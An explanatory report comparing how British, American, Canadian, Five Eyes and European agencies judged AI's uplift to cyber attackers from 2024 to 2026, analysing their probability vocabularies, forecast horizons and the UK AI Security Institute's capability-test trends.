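# Government judgments on how much AI helps cyber attackers, compared across agencies and scored against events, 2024 to 2026

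## Which governments judge AI's effect on cyber attacks, and what do they publish?

Since January 2024, government agencies in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany and France, along with the European Union's cyber security agency, have published their views on how far artificial intelligence (AI) helps people break into computer systems. Many of these views are judgments, which are analysts' statements about what is or will be the case, usually with a word such as "likely" to show how probable they think it is. Ministers use these judgments in public argument as well as in planning. In May 2025 Pat McFadden, a senior British minister, presented one at CYBERUK, the British government's cyber security conference. Tech Monitor quoted him as telling the audience that the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment".

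### The attack chain and AI uplift

For example, a criminal gang might want a ransom from a food distributor. Its members start with the company's website and its employees' public profiles to learn who pays the invoices. They pose as a supplier and email a clerk in the accounts department, who types a password into a fake login page. The password gets them into one computer, where they install malicious software (malware) and work their way across the network to the servers that hold the orders and the backups. They copy the customer records to their own machine, encrypt the originals, delete the backups and demand money.

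Security specialists call this sequence the attack chain. Research on the target is reconnaissance. Tricking the clerk is social engineering, and its most common form is phishing, the use of deceptive messages. Moving across the network is lateral movement, and copying the records out is exfiltration. The gang could instead have used a flaw in the distributor's software. Such a flaw is called a known vulnerability if a fix exists but the company has not installed it, and a zero-day if no fix exists. According to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, 88% of recent incidents at large British organisations began through public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or remote-access services.

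Agencies divide cyber attacks into different stages. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *National Cyber Threat Assessments*, a web page for general readers, describes ransomware in three steps: the attacker gets in, takes control and does the damage. The British NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, uses five stages: reconnaissance, social engineering (with phishing and passwords), tools, lateral movement and exfiltration. It does not include the encryption and ransom note that follow in a ransomware attack.

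AI cyber uplift is how much AI improves an attacker's speed, scale, skill or success compared with the same attacker working without it. AI may help within one stage of an attack, for instance by writing a more convincing email, or between stages. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote in its *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) that agentic AI (AI that plans and acts over many steps) links separate stages of an attack and carries them out with less human direction.

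Uplift measures improvement, so it does not show how dangerous an attacker is. In their 2024 assessment, NCSC analysts rated AI's effect on phishing as "significant uplift (from low base)" for novices and only "uplift" for the most capable states. Novices got the higher rating because they had more room to improve, not because they are better at phishing than a foreign intelligence service. The scale runs from minimal to moderate to plain "uplift" to significant, so "moderate uplift" ranks below "uplift".

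Attacks can also increase without any uplift from AI, because more criminals take up hacking or companies leave old systems online. Defenders use AI too, and the British analysts expected this to offset some of the attackers' gain, though they wrote that it would take more work to establish how much. Attacks on AI systems are also distinct from uplift. The 2024 assessment did not cover them, but its successor, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025, includes judgments on the new openings that AI systems give intruders.

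### The agencies

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. It advises organisations, helps victims of serious attacks and has its own analysts, NCSC Assessment, who combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and open sources. They have written three assessments devoted to AI. The third, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, came out in November 2026 and covers the period to 2028. No other agency seems to have produced a comparable series, so British judgments weigh heavily in any scoring.

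Several U.S. agencies share this work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, publishes an Annual Threat Assessment, primarily for Congress, because the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021 requires one. The series includes ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) and *2025 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025). Cyber attacks are a small part of the assessment. The latest edition (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) begins with border security and drug trafficking, and gives AI and cyber threats about a page each out of more than thirty. Two other agencies write mainly for defenders. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects civilian federal networks and advises the operators of power, water and other essential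 services. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence and also secures military and intelligence systems.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (Cyber Centre) is part of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency. It defends the federal government's networks, and its analysts draw on what they see there and on foreign intelligence. It publishes a broad assessment every two years, most recently the *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026*. The next is due around the end of 2026 and does not seem to have appeared by early December. Between editions, the centre publishes narrower work, such as the ransomware forecast announced in *Cyber Centre releases Ransomware Threat Outlook 2025 to 2027* (2026).

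Australia and New Zealand have the same arrangement of a cyber centre inside a signals intelligence agency. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) publishes a yearly cyber threat report. New Zealand's centre shares its name with the British one, and its main contribution on AI is a piece of advice, NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026). ("Frontier" models are the most advanced ones.)

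The continental European bodies are cyber security agencies, not intelligence services. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) answers to the interior ministry. In 2024 it published a paper on AI's influence on the threat landscape. France's national cyber security agency (ANSSI) sits under the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security, and published a paper on generative AI in 2026. ENISA, the EU's agency, supports member states and publishes a yearly *Threat Landscape* that covers all kinds of cyber threats.

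### Four kinds of document

In a formal intelligence assessment, analysts weigh evidence, some of it secret, and state their judgments in words that stand for ranges of probability. The three British papers on AI are of this kind, as are Canada's assessment, which comes out every two years, and the annual American one.

Annual threat reports mostly describe past events. The NCSC's Annual Review 2026 covers the year to 31 August 2026. Constantin reports that the centre's incident team received 1,831 reports of attacks in that period, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. ENISA and ASD also publish yearly reports of this kind. The BSI and ANSSI papers are not annual, but they are closer to this kind than to the others. The British review also contains forecasts, including one that it is "highly likely" that ransomware attackers will have used AI-powered malware against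 critical national infrastructure by 2028.

Agencies write warnings to leaders for a different purpose, to get boards and chief executives to act. The best-known is a one-page statement on AI from the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes (2026), the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six officials, from the five countries' cyber centres and the NSA, signed it on 22 June 2026. They wrote of the coming change in attack and defence, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Two days later the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) repeated the call in its own statement and referred readers to its formal assessments for the analysis.

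The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, runs capability tests. It gives a model a hacking task, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and records how far the model gets. The result is a measurement, which is much firmer than a judgment, but it holds only for one model under one set of conditions. Whether criminals will use such a model against real companies, which have defenders watching, depends on things that the test leaves out.

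Scoring a forecast requires an event, a deadline and a probability. The NCSC gave all three in May 2025 when it called the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027", although people can still argue about what counts as "advanced". In October 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote that attacks using AI would "likely become more targeted, less visible and harder to detect" as AI improved, but it gave no deadline, so the forecast can never be proved wrong. The Five Eyes leaders gave a rough period, "months", but no probability and no event that an outsider could check.

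Formal assessments also contain judgments that can't be scored against later events. Some describe the present, such as the NCSC's 2025 judgment that attackers were "almost certainly" already using AI. Others forecast a direction without an amount. For example, the NCSC also wrote that AI would almost certainly continue to make parts of an intrusion "more effective and efficient", and it is hard to think of a result that would have proved this wrong. The number of judgments that can be scored is therefore much smaller than the number published.

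### The main publications, January 2024 to December 2026

Until 2026 the agencies published mainly assessments and annual reports. From April 2026 they issued a succession of warnings about frontier AI, starting with NCSC New Zealand's response to a report by the AI company Anthropic on the hacking abilities of its model Mythos Preview. By the end of November the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had followed its October bulletin with another, *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026). In December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, a blog post by Peter Haigh addressed to all organisations.

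| Date | Agency | Publication | Kind | AI alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Jan 2024 | NCSC (UK) | The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat | Formal assessment | Yes |
| 11 Mar 2024 | ODNI (US) | Annual Threat Assessment 2024 | Formal assessment | No |
| Apr 2024 | BSI (Germany) | Paper on AI's influence on the threat landscape | Threat report, one-off | Yes |
| Sep 2024 | ENISA (EU) | Threat Landscape 2024 | Annual threat report | No |
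| 30 Oct 2024 | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026 | Formal assessment | No |
| Mar 2025 | ODNI (US) | Annual Threat Assessment 2025 | Formal assessment | No |
| 7 May 2025 | NCSC (UK) | Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027 | Formal assessment | Yes |
| Oct 2025 | ENISA (EU) | Threat Landscape 2025 | Annual threat report | No |
| 2026 | ANSSI (France) | Paper on generative AI and cyber attacks | Threat report, one-off | Yes |
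| 28 Jan 2026 | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Ransomware Threat Outlook 2025 to 2027 | Formal assessment | No |
| 18 Mar 2026 | U.S. Intelligence Community | Annual Threat Assessment 2026 | Formal assessment | No |
| 23 Apr 2026 | NCSC New Zealand | The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence | Warning, with advice | Yes |
| 22 Jun 2026 | Five Eyes cyber security agencies | Joint statement | Warning | Yes |
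| 24 Jun 2026 | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Statement on frontier AI models | Warning | Yes |
| Late Oct 2026 | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Agentic artificial intelligence is accelerating cyber attacks | Warning, with one undated forecast | Yes |
| 3 Nov 2026 | NCSC (UK), as reported by Constantin | Annual Review 2026 | Annual threat report, with forecasts | No |
| Nov 2026 | NCSC (UK) | Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion | Formal assessment | Yes |
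| 21 Nov 2026 | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Warning on automated and AI-enabled attack tools | Warning | Yes, with other automated tools |
| Dec 2026 | NCSC (UK) | A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response | Warning (blog post) | Yes |

### What a fair comparison holds constant

Judgments about different things can look like a disagreement or a change of mind. In June 2026 Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, gave a speech with a forecast for 2028. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports his forecast that attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale. In November the NCSC used "highly likely" in a 2028 forecast about AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure. Because the two forecasts make different claims, the change in wording doesn't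 show whether the agency had become more certain.

The type of attacker matters just as much. In 2024, British analysts sorted attackers into three classes, from highly capable states to opportunistic criminals, and judged how much AI would help each class at every stage of an attack. The Five Eyes leaders wrote of "malicious actors" in general. Two agencies could both be right if one expects AI to help beginners a great deal and the other expects it to help elite state hackers very little.

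Probability words need careful reading because each agency sets its own ranges for them and reporters change the wording. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), an Associated Press story about the same November review, described AI attacks on infrastructure by 2028 as "likely", a weaker term than "highly likely" in the NCSC's vocabulary.

Each forecast has two dates: the day the analysts stopped taking in evidence and the day by which the forecast should come true. Canada's 2025-2026 assessment used evidence up to 20 September 2024, almost six weeks before publication. The American assessment used information up to 14 March 2026, and ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) announced it four days later. AI developed for about eighteen months between the two cut-offs. An agency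 that forecast something in January 2024 deserves more credit than one that forecast it in late 2026, when the first cases were already in the news.

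## What do "likely" and "almost certainly" mean in each agency's reports?

Britain, Canada and the United States each publish a probability yardstick, a table that ties each term to a numerical range. British intelligence analysts call something "almost certain" if they put its probability at about 95% or more, while Canadian analysts start using the phrase at 90%. Even if analysts judged every probability correctly, up to one in ten of the Canadian forecasts described this way could fail, compared with one in twenty of the British ones.

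### The British, American and Canadian scales

The British probability yardstick comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for analysts across government. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), published six weeks before the NCSC's second AI assessment, gives the current ranges. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, binds the American intelligence agencies. It does not cover CISA's advice to companies, because CISA is not one of those agencies. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security prints its own scale near the front of its 2025-2026 assessment.

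| Step | United Kingdom (PHIA) | United States (Directive 203) | Canada (Cyber Centre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote chance: above 0 to 5% | Almost no chance: 1 to 5% | Almost no chance: 1 to 9% |
| 2 | Highly unlikely: 10 to 20% | Very unlikely: 5 to 20% | Very unlikely: 10 to 24% |
| 3 | Unlikely: 25 to 35% | Unlikely: 20 to 45% | Unlikely: 25 to 39% |
| 4 | Realistic possibility: 40 to under 50% | Roughly even chance: 45 to 55% | Roughly even chance: 40 to 59% |
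| 5 | Likely or probable: 55 to 75% | Likely: 55 to 80% | Likely: 60 to 74% |
| 6 | Highly likely: 80 to 90% | Very likely: 80 to 95% | Very likely: 75 to 89% |
| 7 | Almost certain: 95 to under 100% | Almost certain: 95 to 99% | Almost certainly: 90 to 99% |

"Unlikely" spans 10 percentage points in Britain, 14 in Canada and 25 in the United States, where it reaches 45%. If analysts in all three countries put an event at 42%, the Americans would call it "unlikely", the Canadians a "roughly even chance" and the British a "realistic possibility". A reader comparing the three reports would think the analysts disagreed. "Likely" causes less confusion, but an event at 57% is "likely" in Britain and the United States and only a "roughly even chance" in Canada.

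The British scale also has gaps. It has no term for probabilities between 5 and 10%, 20 and 25%, 35 and 40%, 50 and 55%, 75 and 80%, or 90 and 95%. The gaps cover 30 of the 100 percentage points, and an exactly even chance falls into one of them. They are deliberate. Defence Intelligence (2023), the Ministry of Defence organisation that developed the first version of the scale in the early 2000s, explained that a continuous scale would give "a false impression of accuracy". PHIA marks most of its limits as approximate, so an analyst who settles on 37% presumably picks whichever neighbouring term seems closer. Adjacent American ranges share an endpoint, and each Canadian range starts at the next whole number after the previous one ends.

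None of these numbers is calculated. The Cyber Centre notes that its percentages are not based on statistical analysis. PHIA prefers words to a figure such as 55% because most intelligence judgments do not rely on quantitative data.

It is less clear how closely analysts follow the tables. Dhami (2018) found that intelligence analysts used many different expressions of uncertainty, left out some of the official phrases, and may have used others in unofficial senses. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American security news site, called the directive's scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and argued that analysts seldom consult it. In both British AI assessments, however, the NCSC wrote that its analysts use the yardstick for every assessment, judgment or prediction.

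The agencies do not follow their own probability scales exactly. In January 2024 the NCSC predicted, without using a probability word, that generative AI "will make it difficult for everyone" to tell whether an email or a password reset request is genuine. Canada's Cyber Centre has a smaller inconsistency, in that it lists "possibly" among its qualifiers but does not include the word on its chart.

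### How readers turn the words into numbers

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states that year as a "serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, what odds he and his colleagues had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

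Sherman Kent told this story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) to argue for a fixed vocabulary. His table had five steps, with "almost certain" at 93% (give or take about 6 points) and "probable" at 75% (give or take about 12). He wanted analysts to keep "possible" for things that are neither certain nor impossible and to which nobody can attach odds, and never to modify the word. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that such definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also thought many readers would miss the distinctions however carefully analysts drew them, and Kent admitted they had a point.

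A CIA survey published alongside the essay asked analysts and policy officers what probability they attached to terms like these. The most common answer for "unlikely" was 20% in both groups. For "highly likely", it was 90% among analysts and 80% among policy officers.

Experiments since then have tested whether an official table helps. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, recruited 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, and showed them eight sentences from American intelligence reports. Each sentence contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". The participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability that they thought the writers meant. The researchers divided them at random into four groups:

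- One group saw only the words.
- Another could click on a link to the directive's table.
- The third could see the range by moving the mouse over the word.
- The last had the range in brackets in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (05-20%)".

The researchers then measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15% and the official range is 5 to 20%, the two share 10 points of a combined 19, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% for people who saw only words and 66% for those who also saw numbers in brackets. The link and the mouse-over text helped little, with average overlaps of 39% and 40%, partly because about half of the people in those groups never used them. "Unlikely" had the worst match of the four terms.

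This applies to the cyber assessments, though imperfectly. The NCSC and the Cyber Centre print their scales in the document, where readers are more likely to see them than behind a link. But neither puts the numbers next to the words, and people who hear or read a judgment in a speech or newspaper usually get no scale.

A more recent dataset covers the words that are in the British scale but not the American one. Adam Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, reported on an online quiz that drew more than 5,000 people. The largest open dataset Kucharski had found before then covered just over a hundred people. As Kucharski explains in *CAPphrase*, participants first compared pairs of phrases, then gave a number from 0 to 100 for each of 19 phrases, in random order. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the averages and spread from 5,174 participants' answers.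 The last column of the table below leaves out the lowest and highest tenths of answers.

| Phrase | Official British range | Median answer | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% | 5% | 1 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% | 20% | 5 to 30% |
| Could happen | None | 40% | 15 to 60% |
| May happen | None | 40% | 20 to 60% |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to under 50% | 60% | 25 to 80% |
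| Likely | 55 to 75% | 75% | 60 to 85% |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% | 90% | 75 to 95% |
| Almost certain | 95 to under 100% | 95% | 90 to 99% |
| Will happen | None | 100% | 91 to 100% |

People read most of these words as more extreme than the official ranges. The median reading of "unlikely" is 20%, whereas the midpoint of all three governments' ranges is 30% or slightly above. The CIA's analysts and policy officers also gave 20% in the 1960s. The median reading of "likely" is at the top of the British range.

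The quiz has some weaknesses as evidence about readers of government reports. The participants were volunteers, mostly native English speakers and highly educated, and they saw the phrases without any surrounding text. Context seems to matter, since participants in Wintle and colleagues' study took "unlikely" to mean 29% on average when they read it in a sentence from an intelligence report and 22% when it stood alone. However, some of them had seen the official range while reading the sentences.

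### "Realistic possibility"

"Realistic possibility" divided participants in Kucharski's quiz more than any other phrase. The typical participant took it to mean a 60% chance, but British analysts use it for a range that stops just short of 50%. One in ten participants answered 25% or less, and one in ten answered 80% or more. Kent found nearly the same spread among the officials who had agreed on "serious possibility" in 1951.

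The wording probably explains much of this. "Possibility" suggests modest odds, "realistic" suggests that people should take them seriously, and readers have to guess how much the adjective adds. Kent wanted to ban such combinations for this reason. PHIA kept this one and gave it a numerical range, which helps only readers who look it up. PHIA says its terms match the average reader's understanding "as closely as possible" in the context of what they are reading. The quiz gave no context, so it does not strictly refute that, but the median answer was 10 points above the top of the official range, which is a poor sign. The NCSC seems to know that the phrase is a problem. Both of its AI assessments put the heading "How likely is a 'realistic possibility'?" above the yardstick.

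In May 2025 the NCSC judged that there was a "realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if cyber security measures lagged or stayed the same. A minister who took "realistic possibility" to mean 60% would have thought this outcome more likely than not.

The 2024 assessment's table rates uplift by amount, but its entry for the most capable states' malware and hacking tools is a probability, "realistic possibility of uplift". That means a slightly less than even chance. The same kind of uplift is rated "minimal" for organised criminals and "moderate" for novices. Readers can't rank the three entries without deciding how to weigh the chance of uplift against its size.

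Elsewhere, the same assessment says there is a realistic possibility that the barriers to advanced uses of AI "may become less important over time". Taken literally, this means a 40 to 50% chance that something may happen, and no event could show it to be wrong. Kent had warned against combining expressions of uncertainty in this way.

### Probability and analytic confidence

Analytic confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment are, whatever the probability of the event. Suppose two analysts each put an event at 30%, one using ten years of incident records and the other using two company reports about a technology that changes every few months. The second analyst should have lower confidence, because that estimate could easily become 50% within a few months.

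PHIA has analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They also add a statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from. The American directive also calls for both probability and confidence, but it forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability word in the same sentence. It rules out sentences like "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely", because a hurried reader could remember only the word "high".

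According to National Intelligence University, the October 2002 US estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which proved badly wrong, was among those that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required reviews of whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty or confidence, and the 2007 version of the US directive required analysts to state their level of confidence and the basis for it.

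In its common analytical standards, Britain's PHIA asks analysts to use the yardstick and to make explicit the quality of the information behind their judgments. The NCSC's AI assessments of January 2024 and May 2025 include the yardstick but no confidence ratings. The closest the 2025 paper comes is a warning that AI's use in cyber operations "is changing fast" and that "technical surprise is likely". The Cyber Centre says its analysts evaluate the quality of their information, but its description of the method includes no separate rating to show readers the result.

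This loss matters especially for judgments about AI, because volatility is one of PHIA's tests and few subjects have been more volatile. A company planning its security spending in May 2025 could see that the NCSC thought something was unlikely, but not whether its analysts expected to still think so a year later.

### Sentences with no probability word

Many official sentences about AI and hacking contain no probability word. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* says malicious actors "will also be able to use" newly found software flaws to attack at greater speed and scale. The Swiss government's cyber security centre wrote in *Use of AI in vulnerability management* (2026) that advanced models "can also be misused" to develop malware. Both sentences say that attackers have, or will have, an ability, without saying how likely anyone is to use it, or how often. Kent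 had noticed the same ambiguity in "could", which American analysts used both for "it is possible that the Soviets will" and for "the Soviets have the capability to".

"May" commits an agency to even less, because it rules out only impossibility. But the quiz participants took it to mean a chance of about 40%. An agency that writes "may" therefore gives many readers the impression of a substantial forecast without risking being wrong. PHIA wants its analysts to avoid such wording, and cites "if X were to occur then Y might happen" as an example of what not to write.

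"Is expected to" looks stronger. Kent would have grouped "we expect" with "probably", in a band from 63 to 87%, and he hoped that the similar phrase "we anticipate" would fall out of use. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies still used a passive form of it in June 2026, when they wrote that frontier AI models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations". The passive makes it unclear who anticipates this.

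The agencies' best-known sentence, "The timeline is not years, it is months", has no probability word, and readers would naturally treat it like "will happen", as close to 100%. Later in the same statement, the agencies made a weaker claim, that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". A board member could accept the weaker claim and still doubt that attack and defence would change fundamentally within months.

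Britain's NCSC expresses more uncertainty in its own assessments than in a joint statement with its allies. In June the Five Eyes leaders, including Richard Horne of the NCSC, wrote that AI "accelerates the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". In November the summary of the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) called AI "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. The claims are nearly the same, but "highly likely" leaves a 10 to 20% chance of being wrong. Horne also used a graded "likely" and a date, 2028, in a June lecture that RUSI reported.

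The blunter style is defensible. The leaders wanted executives to install security updates faster and replace old systems, and those steps make sense whether the forecast has a 60% or a 95% chance of being right. Kent's poets would have added that a chief executive will remember "months" better than "highly likely". But readers can't tell how sure the six signatories were, or whether they all had the same probability in mind.

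Probability words also change on their way to the public. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) summarised the June statement as a warning that advanced models are "likely" to increase cyber risk over the coming months, which adds a probability that the agencies never gave. More often the doubt disappears. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, kept the NCSC's "highly likely" for its November forecast about AI-powered malware, but headlines elsewhere went in several directions:

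- Constantin's had "likely".
- The one in The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) had "must expect".
- ABC News had "will face".
- The agency's own announcement, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), had "UK facing".

On the British scale, the forecast meant a probability of 80 to 90%. Someone who read only the headlines could have put the probability anywhere from 55% to 100%.

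### One "unlikely" on three scales

In May 2025, the NCSC judged fully automated attacks by 2027 "unlikely", which means a probability of 25 to 35% on the British scale. The same word means 20 to 45% on the American scale and 25 to 39% on the Canadian scale.

The midpoint of the range is 30% on the British scale, 32% on the Canadian and 32.5% on the American, so scoring the forecast by that number alone will give much the same result on all three. The upper end varies more, from 35%, where the odds are nearly two to one against the event, to 45%, where they are close to even.

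Whether the difference between the scales matters depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution is worth its cost only if the chance of such attacks is above 40%. The British range is entirely below 40%, so the precaution isn't worth buying, but the American range extends to both sides of 40% and doesn't settle the question. For a cheaper precaution that is worth buying at 10%, all three scales lead to the same decision.

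The whole British range for "unlikely" fits inside the American and Canadian ranges, so the NCSC's "unlikely" would also have been "unlikely" in an American or Canadian report. But an American "unlikely" can mean 42%, which is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale.

Analysts and their readers differ by more than any of these shifts in the midpoint. The median quiz participant took "unlikely" to mean 20%, 10 points below the middle of the British range, and one in ten answered 5% or less. The NCSC's next sentence, "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop," encouraged a low reading. It has no probability word and, taken literally, rules out an outcome that the NCSC had just given about a 30% chance.

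Kent described this difficulty with "unlikely" in a 1964 footnote. A 30% chance of something important is highly significant, he wrote, but the word makes it sound more remote than the analyst intends. He recommended using a few more words. In the format that Wintle and colleagues found worked best, the British judgment would have read "unlikely (25-35%)".

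## What period does each forecast cover, and what does it assume?

In May 2025, the NCSC wrote that fully automated, advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027", giving them a chance of about 30%. It is unclear whether that period ends at the start of 2027, which would make it 20 months long, or at the end, which would make it 32. Other agencies' forecasts cover periods from "months" to two years or more, and some of their publications make no forecast.

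### The horizons side by side

| Publication | Stated period | When the forecasts fall due |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC (UK), January 2024 | "Next two years", but also "next eighteen months", "to 2025" and "before 2025" | Between the end of 2024 and 24 January 2026 |
| NCSC (UK), May 2025 | "To 2027" and "by 2027" | Between 1 January and 31 December 2027 |
| NCSC (UK), November 2026 | "To 2028" | Between 1 January and 31 December 2028 |
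| Canada's national assessment, October 2024 | 2025-2026, from the title | 31 December 2026 |
| Canada's ransomware outlook, January 2026 | 2025 to 2027, from the title | 31 December 2027 |
| U.S. Annual Threat Assessment | New edition each March | About a year later, unless a judgment has its own date |
| Five Eyes statement, June 2026 | "Months" | No date |

The first British assessment uses several forecast periods. The headline judgments cover two years, but NCSC analysts also thought that more advanced uses of AI were unlikely "before 2025", which was eleven months away. If such uses had appeared in the summer of 2025, they would not have contradicted that forecast, even though they fell within the two years.

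The periods in the table for Canada and the United States are mostly inferred from titles and publication dates. Canada's ransomware outlook was published after the first of the three years in its title had ended.

The vaguest period is the "months" in the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). Five months had passed by December, and a reader could still reasonably allow the forecast another year. A month before the Five Eyes statement, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used almost the same phrase, "months, not years", in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* to describe how long it takes for the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete to double. We can't infer from a short doubling time when attack and defence will have changed fundamentally.

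The ENISA, ASD, BSI and ANSSI reports mostly describe the present or the recent past, so they have no forecast period to compare. Some British and Canadian publications do the same. For example, an NCSC blog post of 24 November described attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

### When does "to 2027" end?

The NCSC did not make clear when its May 2025 forecasts end. It used "by 2027" for its forecast about known vulnerabilities, which normally means before 2027 begins, so the forecasts would fall due on 1 January 2027. But in the press release for the assessment, the NCSC wrote of "the next two years", which end in May 2027.

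The 2024 assessment suggests an even later end date for the forecast about fully automated attacks. It uses "to 2025" alongside "the next two years", and two years from January 2024 covers all of 2025. If "to 2027" has the same meaning, the forecast runs until 31 December 2027. This seems the most natural reading of "to", though the NCSC gave no exact date.

A forecast for 2028 has the same problem. Constantin quotes the NCSC's Annual Review as saying it is "highly likely" that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations for geopolitical ends "by 2028". That could mean by the start of 2028, 14 months after publication, or by the end, almost 26 months after. The headline of the NCSC announcement gave "within two years" for attacks on critical infrastructure, a period that would end in November 2028.

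### Spreading a 30% chance over the months

The choice of end date changes how much should already have happened. Suppose the chance of a fully automated, advanced attack is 30% over 32 months and equally high in every month. Dividing 30 by 32 gives 0.94% a month, but this is slightly too low, because each month's chance applies only if the event hasn't happened yet. The correct monthly chance, which statisticians call a hazard rate, is the number h that solves

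(1 − h)³² = 0.70

The answer is about 1.1%. Nineteen months had passed by early December 2026, and the chance of the event having happened by then is 1 − (1 − h)¹⁹, or roughly 19%. Shorter periods give higher figures:

| Reading of "to 2027" | Length | Chance per month | Chance by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | 20 months | 1.8% | 29% |
| Two years from publication | 24 months | 1.5% | 25% |
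| End of 2027 | 32 months | 1.1% | 19% |

Assuming an even rate and the latest end date, if 19 months pass without an event, the chance of one in the remaining 13 months should fall to about 13%, which British analysts would call "highly unlikely".

But an even rate means that attackers are no more likely to succeed in the last month than in the first, which is hard to believe if the AI they use keeps improving.

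### How fast the technology was moving

AISI tests AI models on a set of self-contained hacking tasks. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then works out how long a task can be, in human time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. AISI calls this length a "time horizon", which is unrelated to the period a forecast covers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

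In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI wrote in May 2026 that it was unclear whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

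These estimates depend on how much computing the testers allow. AISI had limited each model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per task. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the middle of 2026, compares this with a limit of 50 million. The higher limit raised the task length for the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. It also made the trend for models from the previous year about 60% steeper. That would cut the estimated doubling time from 4.7 months to just under 3, but this conversion is rough because the two trends cover different models.

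This seems to be AISI's newest evidence on the doubling time. Another estimate from the same tasks would be difficult, because the longest task takes an expert 12 hours and Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of more than 8 hours on every attempt. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026", after two models broke into its hardest simulated network. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected that network to hold "for a lot longer".

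Other researchers have found similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research estimates a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019. AISI used results from METR, a research non-profit, to derive a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering tasks.

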